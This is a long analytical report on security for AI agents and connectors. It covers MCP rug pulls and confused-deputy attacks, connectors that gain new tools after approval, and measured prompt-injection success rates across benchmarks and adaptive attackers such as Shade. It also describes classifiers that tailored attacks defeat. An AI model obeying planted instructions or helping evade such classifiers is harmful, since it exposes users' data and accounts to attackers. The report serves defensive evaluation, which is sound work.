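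The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol allows a server's tool list to change over time, but forbids the server from varying it between connections or as a side effect of other requests. A malicious server can ignore this rule, and the tools page does not require the client to check for violations.

Authorisation determines which services a client may use on a user's behalf. Under Model Context Protocol documentation from before the July release, it is optional, and local servers should take their credentials from the computer's environment instead. If developers do use authorisation, Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a client to specify which server it wants a token for. Each server must check that the tokens it receives were meant for it, so a malicious notes server cannot reuse the user's token at the mail server.

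Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also covers a confused deputy attack that does not involve a language model. Some MCP servers connect many AI applications to an outside service under one shared identity. Once a user approves that identity, the service may store the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a new application and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the service skips its consent screen and the attacker gets access to the account. The server must therefore ask the user to approve each application separately, showing the application's name, the scopes it requests and where the token will go.

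These requirements show that Mohiuddin was wrong to claim, in a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, that the specification has no binding security requirements. But they would not have stopped the WhatsApp or GitHub attacks, in which the agent used access the user had granted.

The guidance on scopes also weakens its own advice to start with a few low-risk scopes. If the server does not specify which scopes an operation needs, the client falls back to requesting every scope the server lists. The user then has to notice on the consent screen that the list is too long.

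### Whether the protocol itself adds risk

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) argues that MCP's design makes attacks more likely to succeed, however carefully developers implement it. The researchers ran 847 attack scenarios, 710 of them adapted from two existing benchmarks, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They used five MCP servers. Four handled files, code repositories, a database and Slack messages, and the researchers wrote the fifth as a hostile server. For comparison, they gave the models the same tools as direct function calls without MCP, keeping the planted text and prompting style the same.

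| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted in a file or record | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Attack spreading from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Prompt sent by a server ("sampling") | No equivalent | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

The abstract gives the increase as 23 to 41%, but the results show 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. A separate comparison with published benchmark results found an increase of only 7 to 15 points. All three models are old, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current agents.

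Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest increase to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers, but an application that calls functions directly normally has no such boundaries either, and it also puts all the results into one context. If the tools, the planted text and the prompting were really the same in both conditions, the model should have received nearly the same input. Maloyan and Namiot do not explain what made the difference. It could have been how the test software presented the text to the model, which would be a fault in the application.

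The sampling result has no baseline because sampling was an MCP feature, which let a server ask the host's model to answer a prompt. The three applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) did not show users that such a prompt came from a server. According to the release post for the protocol's July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can no longer start these requests itself and can only ask for input in reply to a client's call. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports that sampling is now deprecated, with a twelve-month transition.

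The opposing view is that the host application is at fault, since it chooses what to put in the context and what to show the user. MCP doesn't prevent a host from storing hashes of descriptions or displaying a full message. Willison likewise traces the danger to combining powerful tools with untrusted text, which developers can do without MCP. Maloyan and Namiot reply that the specification allows unsafe hosts by not addressing these safeguards, and that a binding rule would leave developers less discretion.

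Their reply is convincing for rug pulls. The protocol lets strangers put text directly into the model's context and change it later, whereas a developer who builds a direct integration usually writes the tool descriptions. The protocol could require every compliant host to ask the user again after a change, which would take little work. The case against the protocol is much weaker for the GitHub attack. An MCP message can identify the server that sent an issue, but this does not stop the model from following instructions in the issue's text.

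Maloyan and Namiot largely accept this limit. They designed an extension, AttestMCP, that makes servers prove their identity with signed certificates and requires the user's permission before data passes between servers. It cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. They attribute most of the remaining successful attacks to hostile content retrieved by a non-malicious server, a problem they say no protocol can fix.

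Even the 12.4% may be optimistic, because it assumes that users read each permission request carefully. AttestMCP's 8.7% success rate for attacks between servers also matches the paper's figure for a complete ban on passing data between servers. Under that ban, agents finished only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without any ban. AttestMCP's default lets the user permit each transfer. In the paper's earlier test of that setting, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents finished 87.4% of their tasks.

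The NSA calls MCP "underspecified" and says that its security currently depends on how carefully developers implement it. It also warns that a server can gain new capabilities after approval without the user being told, even if the change is well meant.

### Local servers run as the user's own programs

A local MCP server is a program on the user's computer. Unless the client restricts it, it has the same rights as the client, which usually means it can open every file the user can. A malicious server can therefore read a user's diary directly, without tricking the model into reading it.

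Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* therefore does not treat this as a flaw in the protocol. A malicious local server can already run any code it likes "by virtue of being run", and the stdio channel that connects it to the client "is not a sandbox." Anyone who wants to limit the server has to use the operating system.

The security firm OX Security challenged this position in April 2026, reporting that the client runs whatever command its configuration specifies, even if no working server starts. The firm estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Stands By MCP STDIO Design That Researchers Say Enables Command Execution*. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was by design and declined to change the protocol.

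Anthropic is right that a client has to run a command to start a local program. But its position assumes people know what they are installing, and OX's other test suggests they often can't. The firm submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories where users look for MCP servers. Nine published it without a security review, according to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% had readers run code straight from a GitHub address without checking whether anyone had altered it.

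A non-malicious local server can still expose private data through an ordinary bug. *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a WhatsApp MCP server that accepted requests on the user's computer without authentication. Another program on that computer could use the server to send WhatsApp messages and take the user's files. Version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw. Making the model more resistant to prompt injection would not have prevented this, because the other program could contact the server directly.

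### PhantomPulse: a shared vault and a trusted plugin

Attackers can also use a notes application to take over a computer without involving an AI agent. Elastic Security Labs' *Phantom in the vault* describes a campaign against people working in finance and cryptocurrency. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers approached them on LinkedIn, posing as a venture capital firm, then moved the conversation to a Telegram group with several supposed partners.

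The attackers got their targets to open a shared vault, the folder where Obsidian keeps notes. They abused two legitimate community plugins: Shell Commands, which runs operating system commands from inside Obsidian, and Hider, which hides parts of its interface. Opening the vault silently ran the attackers' code. On Windows, that code delivered PhantomPulse, a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The campaign also targeted Macs.

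Elastic's own security product blocked the attack it observed at an early stage, so its report is evidence of a real attempt but not of stolen notes. *Phantom in the Vault* (2026), from the security vendor Gurucul, calls PhantomPulse "AI-assisted", which may mean that the attackers used AI to write it. Either way, the infection did not depend on a model following planted text.

A planted instruction works only if the model follows it, and models often refuse. But a plugin's command runs whenever its conditions are met, so model training, delimiters and source labels don't protect against it. The useful precautions are keeping plugins disabled in a vault from a stranger and limiting what Obsidian can do on the computer. A local MCP server for notes calls for the same caution because it can run code as a plugin does, and it also puts its own text into the model's context.

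## Connectors whose permissions grow after approval

A connector can gain new powers after a user approves it, even with no attacker involved. When its developer adds a tool for deleting files or sending messages, the assistant offers that tool to the model. According to PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed between mid-May and the end of June 2026. Existing connectors gained 1,686 tools, and developers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Twenty-one connectors that could only read, 16 in ChatGPT and 5 in Claude, gained tools that create, edit or delete content, a much rarer but more serious change.

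The table shows some of the largest changes. A dash means that PromptArmor gave no figure.

| Connector | Tools | Tools that write | Tools marked destructive | Scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox | 8 to 24 | 3 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 8 |
| Google Drive | 35 to 47 | – | 9 to 16 | – |
| Slack | 14 to 32 | – | – | 1 to 34 |
| Miro | 5 to 31 | 1 to 15 | – | – |

Google Drive's new tools let the model delete, share, upload and overwrite files. The connector already had nine destructive tools, so its users were already exposed to some of these risks. Dropbox's connector had none at the start, and a user who approved it in mid-May would have had a much more powerful connector by July than the one they approved.

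### Scopes, tools and annotations

Connectors to private accounts commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets a program access an account without having the password. When the user presses "Connect", the service shows a consent screen listing the permissions, called scopes, the connector requests. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token, which the connector sends with every later request. The service refuses any request that the token's scopes do not cover.

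| | Example | Who sets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Permission to write files | The service, with the user's consent | Limits what the service will accept |
| Tool | "Delete file" | The connector's developer | Lets the model request an action |
| Annotation | "Destructive" | The connector's developer | Helps the assistant decide whether to ask the user first |

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* define three annotations. "readOnlyHint" is true for a tool that only retrieves, calculates or previews something. "destructiveHint" is true for a tool that may delete, overwrite, cancel or irreversibly send something, and an undo option alone does not make it false. "openWorldHint" is true for a tool, such as a web search, that reaches public or open-ended places.

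A tool's annotations do not restrict what it can do. In a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Clients are supposed to assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive, but some follow this rule less strictly than others.

### A permission that outlasts its task

Suppose a user asks an assistant to save one scanned receipt to cloud storage. The connector has a search tool and an upload tool, and it requests permission to read and write every file. The user agrees, and the job takes a minute.

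A month later the developer adds tools for overwriting files and sharing them by link. The storage service's write permission covers both actions. As long as the connector can still use or renew its token, the new tools work immediately, and the service need not show the consent screen again. The user agreed to this access to save a receipt, but the agent can now overwrite or share anything in the account.

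If the user had granted a scope that covered only adding new files, the overwriting tool would have failed until the user reconnected and agreed to more. A narrow scope therefore requires the user to approve new kinds of access, which a connector with a broad scope could start using unnoticed. MCP's guidance makes broad grants more likely because its fallback is for the client to request every scope the server lists.

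A user can make ChatGPT ask before every action, but this does not revoke the access already granted at the connected service, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. To stop future access, the user has to disconnect the account.

### How much of the change matters

PromptArmor advertises its own connector monitoring at the end of the study. The headline figure of one change every nine minutes works out to about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or an average of one per connector every 16 days. But 63% of connectors did not change at all, and the 18 vendors with the most changes accounted for about 28% of the total.

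Many of the changes were probably harmless, such as a clearer description or a corrected input. PromptArmor doesn't estimate how many were risky, and it reports no harm from any of them. The 37% is also hard to interpret because PromptArmor must have observed many of the 2,517 connectors for only part of the study. The two directories together held 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June.

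Some of the apparent growth may be newly published information. PromptArmor reports that 283 connectors began to put their own instructions into the model's context. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* shows that ChatGPT only began reading such instructions in May 2026, so some servers may have been sending the same text for months. In those cases, the change was in ChatGPT rather than the connectors, but it was still a real change for users because the text could affect ChatGPT for the first time.

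Dropbox's rise from zero scopes to eight probably occurred because the directory began to list scopes. Dropbox had three tools that could write at the start, and those already needed some form of permission. For Google Drive, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes how the Drive app took over the actions of separate Docs, Sheets and Slides apps. If this merger happened during the study, it could explain much of the increase. A user who had connected all four apps would have gained little, while someone who had connected only Drive would have gained new ways to edit documents.

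Relabeling is a less likely explanation for the changes to the 21 read-only connectors, because PromptArmor reports that they gained new tools. They make up less than 1% of the connectors, but their users had the most reason to think the agent could not change anything.

### What the MCP registry shows

Two independent studies of the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, are less alarming. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots covering 19,099 servers over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed some part of their registry record, and 3.3% changed their description. Of the servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed, and the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

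This concentration makes a rate of change misleading. A typical day saw 1.465% of records change. If each change hit a random server, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 0.358

or about 36%, three times what Bharti measured. The same servers kept changing, as PromptArmor's busiest vendors did.

Bharti's lower figures do not refute PromptArmor's, because the registry does not record a server's tools. It holds only a general description of each server, at most 100 characters long, and a developer can add a deletion tool without editing that description. The closest evidence is the tool count that 861 servers include in their descriptions. These counts rose 248 times and fell 17 times, which fits PromptArmor's finding of growth, although developers have more reason to advertise new tools than removed ones.

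*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 51.1% of servers with more than one published version had changed their description, software packages or web address. Servers with only one version cannot show a change, so the share across the whole registry is lower, at 21%, close to Bharti's figure of a quarter. Kraishan also reports "silent" changes in 40.6% of servers with several versions, but that figure includes every rewritten description, however trivial.

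More worryingly, 370 servers kept their name while moving to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from the kind of takeover used in a rug pull. A scan of source code for 14,353 servers found no openly malicious instructions in tool descriptions. This supports the view that most changes are innocent, though the scan could miss disguised instructions.

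### Connectors that call another AI service

A connector can also change where private data goes without gaining a tool or a scope. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 were highly likely to call a second AI service. The firm flagged 386 of 7,517 tools, about 5%. Some of Box's tools, for example, use Box's own AI to answer questions about stored documents. A search of Zoom meetings may send the query to any of twelve outside companies that process data for Zoom's AI.

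PromptArmor assessed what the tools probably do and did not observe data reaching another service. Using a second service would not necessarily mean a leak, since Box already holds the documents and may have a contract with the company that runs the model. But a developer can replace that model without changing the tool's name, description, annotation or scope. A "read-only" label would still be correct, and someone who monitors only those fields would not notice the change.

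### What the directories check

Anthropic scans each submitted connector automatically. Its rules require separate tools for reading and writing, correct annotations, and descriptions that match what the tools do. They forbid descriptions that contain hidden instructions or interfere with other tools. A connector that passes gets the "Community" label by default. Anthropic selects some connectors for "Verified" status, which requires reviewers to test every tool.

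Anthropic's *Connector verification* once described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". Anthropic now says that they are tested for quality and compatibility, that verification is not a security audit, and that developers can change their tools afterwards. Developers make these changes by updating the server. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* told developers that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools on its next connection. Anthropic says that a reviewer must still approve changes to the tool names shown in the directory, but that the tools themselves can change without approval.

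OpenAI continues to check plugins after publication. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a test account for the first review, along with five cases in which the tools should work and three in which they should not act. OpenAI then scans the plugin's server daily. A changed tool goes live if it passes automated checks. If the scan flags the change, ChatGPT keeps the old definition. If it flags a new tool, ChatGPT withholds that tool.

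OpenAI's earlier rule was stricter. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, jbrodriguez asked why an edited description never appeared in ChatGPT. The answer was that ChatGPT used a reviewed snapshot and that any change to the tools needed a new review. If this rule applied during PromptArmor's study, the 16 ChatGPT connectors that gained write tools had passed a review before users got those tools.

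However, directories review changes without asking users to approve them. PromptArmor found that changes rarely came with a notification or a new request for consent. One exception is a change of server address in Claude's directory. Anthropic keeps existing connections on the old address, and users who want the new one have to remove the connector, add it again and sign in.

### Pinned versions

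A client can pin a connector by keeping the tool definitions that someone reviewed and ignoring later ones. ChatGPT's snapshots did this, but a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* pointed out that ChatGPT still sent calls to the developer's live server. The developer could therefore change what a tool did without changing its description, a gap that storing hashes of descriptions also leaves. Pinning works better for a local server, where the client can check that the program itself is unchanged.

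Pinning also delays improvements, because a corrected tool description has to wait for review just as a new deletion tool does. OpenAI's current system reduces this delay, but users have to trust the automated checks.

### Renewed consent

Kraishan recommends asking users for approval again when a server moves to a different host. Asking about every change would be too disruptive, because at PromptArmor's average rate of change, a person with ten connectors would get about 230 requests a year, nearly all of them for trivial changes.

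Asking for approval only when a read-only connector gains a write tool would reduce the requests to roughly one every 17 months. But that rule would have missed the tools added to the Dropbox and Google Drive connectors, which could already write. PromptArmor counted 196 new ChatGPT tools that OpenAI had marked as destructive. Asking about each one would add about one request a month for the same person, or fewer if several tools arrived together. That seems reasonable, since the person would learn that an agent can now delete files. The directory would have to check the labels itself, because a developer could avoid the request by labeling a deletion tool harmless.

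### Per-tool switches

Workplace administrators already have a good version of this control. OpenAI lets them enable all new actions, only new read actions, or none, although some apps lack the setting. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* explains that Claude does not see tools that an administrator has blocked, so planted text cannot get it to call them.

The safest default is to leave new write tools off until someone turns them on. This would have contained the growth of all 21 read-only connectors, even if nobody noticed it. But few people may change such settings themselves. Only about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, according to Model Context Protocol.

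Changing a setting in the assistant also leaves the token's permissions unchanged. But Anthropic lets administrators choose which scopes Claude may request if their organisation connects its members through a central login.

### Expiring grants

An expiring grant would solve the problem of the saved receipt. If the access had ended that evening, the tools added a month later would not have worked until the user reconnected the account.

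Expiry can also make approvals less tiresome. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user tired of confirming every small edit in Notion asked OpenAI for an option to allow bulk updates for 30 minutes. None of the four permission levels OpenAI describes has a time limit. A limit in ChatGPT alone would stop the model from acting but leave the token valid, so the connected service would have to end the grant too.

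Access that expires suits single jobs better than recurring ones, because an agent that files receipts every night would stop working whenever its access ran out. For a single job, a user can get much the same protection today by disconnecting the account afterwards, but has to remember to do it.

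## How often current models obey planted instructions

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In one large test from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 followed about one planted instruction in 1,400. In another test from the same month, it followed nearly one in ten, because the attacks came from a program that had trained on the test's own scenarios. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attack.

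### AgentDojo and the weakness of fixed attacks

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024, and many later tests share its basic design. It simulates an office workspace with mail, a calendar and files, as well as a Slack workspace, a bank account and a travel service. The agent gets one of 97 user tasks, such as finding the time of a meeting. The test software plants an instruction in the data the agent has to read, telling it to do something else, such as forward a message to a stranger. Pairing every user task with every planted instruction in the same setting produces 629 cases.

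After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts. This gives one score for usefulness (how many user tasks the agent completed, with and without an attack) and one for security (how often the injected task succeeded). Both are needed because an agent can score well on security without completing the user's task, either by refusing to open any mail or by abandoning the job when it notices the planted text.

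AgentDojo came with a fixed set of attack texts, which models can learn to resist, so low success rates can be misleading. The US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, demonstrated this in January 2025 with an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) then wrote new attacks using some of the office tasks, and the institute tried these on tasks the red-teamers had not used. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases against the same model, so the original 11% mostly reflected how weak the old attacks were.

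### Gray Swan's benchmark

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, gets stronger attacks by running public competitions to hijack frontier models. It worked with the US and UK government institutes and several AI developers to turn the results into a benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. The attackers' goals include leaking private data, destroying data and making payments the user did not intend.

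Fable 5.1 followed the planted instruction in 0.1% of single attempts, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. These rates come from five successes in 7,124 runs, so the true rates for these attacks could easily be half or double the measured ones.

With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% when it did coding tasks, and 0.0% when it called tools. A notes or mail connector works through tool calls, so the 0.0% figure is the most relevant to a personal knowledge system. An agent that reaches the same notes by clicking through a browser is closer to the 4.1% case.

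The best model from another developer in Anthropic's results was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. This comparison is more meaningful than most because it used the same benchmark for all the models, but the conditions were not identical. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but with Anthropic's ordinary blocking classifiers on. The classifiers sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded about as often whichever model answered.

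The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks, none of them written against Fable 5.1. The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest how quickly such a score can go out of date. When Anthropic released that model, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. In the September results, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%.

### An attacker that trains on the test

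Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security, so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search and reinforcement learning, with some human help. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. Shade had therefore adapted to the scenarios and to related models, but not to the model being tested.

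The table shows the results for models that reasoned before acting. "Probes" are Anthropic's classifiers for planted instructions. A scenario counts as broken if at least one of the 200 attempts worked.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
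| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the public benchmark but much worse on this test, so a single ranking of models by "resistance to prompt injection" would hide the difference between the two tests' results. Anthropic describes the set-up as deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker would not know the exact task and would risk detection with every attempt. The 9.26% therefore does not estimate how often Fable 5.1 fails in ordinary use, but it does show that the model still has weaknesses that the 1,804 known attacks mostly missed.

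Browser agents show the largest reported improvement. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what people do online, the true share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds could be as high as about 2.3% (3 divided by 129, a standard approximation for a 95% upper limit). Anthropic also says that browser attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7 still succeed against more recent models when the additional safeguards are off, so at least some of the protection comes from the software around the model.

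### OpenAI's and Google's figures

OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, generated these direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and slightly less often against its sister models, Terra and Luna.

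*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the next-generation model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. Cross writes for a small news site, so these figures deserve less confidence than figures from OpenAI's own documents. If Cross's figures are right, the indirect one matters most for a private notes agent, which faces mainly indirect attacks.

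These averages don't measure what happens when an attacker keeps trying, and they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. VentureBeat gives an earlier example of this mismatch. OpenAI's published score of 0.963 measured robustness to known attacks in one setting. Anthropic's published rate of 31.5% was the success rate per attempt, across 129 browser environments, of an attacker that adapted in real time.

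Google publishes less. VentureBeat found that the Gemini 3 model card listed prompt injection under mitigations but gave no number. Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available to developers in October 2026, adds real-time screening, according to *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a blog post by the vendor Future AGI.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since these tests, so the rates above are for the previous versions. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

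### From one attempt to a hundred

A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make a hundred attempts.

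But real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually overstates what repetition alone achieves. The next table compares its predictions with measured results. The tests differ too much to support comparisons between models. For Fable 5.1, the measured figure is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
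|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US government test | 57% | 25 | over 99% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Shade, no probes | 9.26% | 200 | over 99% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Shade, with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |

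The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, which are for the model without added safeguards.

The measured rates are lower mainly because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all tasks are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because attacks on the immune half always fail. Fable 5.1's results show the same pattern. Nine of the 40 scenarios survived all 200 attempts, which would be practically impossible if every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success.

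Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can reword the next one, so later attempts may be better. A text that works once will often work again on the same model. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. At a 0.1% success rate, independent attempts would hijack about one agent per thousand. In practice, most texts would probably hijack none, while an unusually good one could hijack hundreds. The attacker can also test texts on their own account before sending any.

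Results for Opus 4.6 also show why an attack success rate should be reported with the setting in which it was measured. In a constrained coding environment, VentureBeat reports, the model resisted all 200 attempts with no added safeguards. With a graphical interface, the attacker got through at least once within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

### What training does

Developers train models against prompt injection with simulated tasks in which a document or tool result contains a planted command. They reward the model for finishing the user's task and penalise it for obeying the command. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in documents and tool results. Google lists this kind of adversarial training among its defences for Gemini.

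Finding enough varied attacks is difficult because people write good ones slowly, so OpenAI built GPT-Red to produce them automatically. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. A developer can then train the next model on the attacks it finds.

Training works everywhere the model runs and requires no setup by the user. But it only makes the model less likely to obey planted instructions and does not guarantee that it won't. If models recognise attacks partly by their style, as the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest, a new style of attack can succeed until the developer adds it to the training data. Training also cannot do much when the planted text resembles the user's own habits, as in the "Paperwork routine" note.

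### What injection classifiers do

An injection classifier is a separate program that examines incoming text and estimates whether it contains a planted instruction. Anthropic's probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. If a probe flags a result, the application can remove the text, warn the model or stop. (Anthropic also uses a second kind of classifier in Claude Code, which reviews the agent's actions.)

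In the Shade test, the probes cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, preventing 78% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. The number of scenarios that the attacker eventually broke fell by less, from 31 to 18. The first reduction is more useful for estimating how many attacks will get through, but the second is more relevant to someone facing a persistent attacker.

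A classifier can always catch more attacks by flagging more text, but false alarms limit how much a developer can let it flag. Suppose a user's agent reads 10,000 messages, ten of which contain attacks. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would catch nine or ten attacks and flag about 100 harmless messages, so more than 90% of its alarms would be false. Blocking every flagged message would make the agent miss real mail, and if the agent asks the user about each one, the user soon stops reading the warnings.

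Attackers can also word their instructions to get past a classifier, as the EchoLeak email did with Microsoft's by never mentioning an AI. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences, including classifiers and special training, by tailoring their attacks to each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues broke 12 this way, most of them with success rates above 90%, although many of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Google DeepMind similarly found that basic defences for Gemini became ineffective against an automated attacker that adapted to them, according to The Hacker News (2025).

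### Whether 95% is good enough

In his essay on the lethal trifecta, Willison dismisses products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. He considers 95% a failing grade in web security because attackers deliberately look for the other 5%. If a filter has a 5% chance of missing each new variant of an attack, an attacker who tries 20 variants has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past it.

The opposing view is that imperfect layers are worth having because they make attacks harder. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends combining the model's own resistance with other defences and testing them continually against adaptive attacks. An attack must then get past the model's training, the classifier and any limits the application sets. If a model obeyed 2% of planted instructions and a classifier missed 5% of those, only one attack in 1,000 would succeed. This assumes that the two fail independently,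 which is too optimistic because a message that reads like normal office mail may get past both. Still, the Shade results show that the second layer helps a good deal even against a trained attacker.

Willison has the better argument on what an agent should be allowed to do. A user whose agent has all three parts of the trifecta is relying on the model never to fail badly, and no published test justifies that reliance. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Even zero failures in a test would not establish that a model is reliable across settings, a limit OpenAI acknowledges for its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

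But his grade is too harsh as a judgment on whether to use classifiers and trained models at all. Most people will connect their mail to an agent anyway, and an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts is more likely to give up or get caught than one who needs two. A failure rate of one in 1,000 may be acceptable for an action the user can undo, such as putting the wrong label on a note. It is too high for sending out a medical letter, where the protection has to come from limits that hold even when the model obeys the attacker.

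### Attacks outside the laboratory

The success rates don't measure how often anyone attempts an attack. TechRepublic stresses that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability also depends on how many attackers there are, whether their text reaches an agent, and what the agent can do.

The evidence of real harm is much weaker than the evidence that attacks are possible. Researchers staged the Notion, Cowork, Copilot and Rovo attacks, and Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers. However, Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, which implies that some organisations have had such breaches, but the average doesn't show how many. The estimate is also weak evidence about planted documents in particular, because Cross attributes the cost to indirect attacks in the article's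 summary but describes IBM's figure in the text as covering prompt injection in general.

The PhantomPulse campaign against Obsidian users is better documented, but it did not rely on prompt injection. Criminals may have had little reason so far to use prompt injection, which fails most of the time, when more dependable methods are available. That could change as more people give agents access to their mail and money, because one successful injection could then reach many victims.

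Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed, since a successful injection leaves little trace. To count real attacks, service providers would have to search their users' incoming mail and documents for planted instructions, then check what the agents did next.

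## Approval prompts and automatic reviewers

Reviewing an agent's actions before they run can stop a harmful one, whether the agent is following a planted instruction or making its own mistake. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user before each action, run in a sandbox so that it asks less often, or let a second model approve actions in the user's place. Anthropic's published figures on all three come from programming, but they also matter for notes and mail because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that the automatic reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

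Claude Code's settings, which Anthropic calls permission modes, differ in what the agent may do without asking.

| Mode | What Claude Code may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the working folder and run read-only commands |
| Plan | Read and explore, but edit nothing until the user approves a written plan |
| Accept edits | Also create, edit, move and delete files in the working folder |
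| Auto | Whatever a fixed rule or the reviewing model allows |
| Don't ask | Only what manual mode allows or the user approved in advance; it refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

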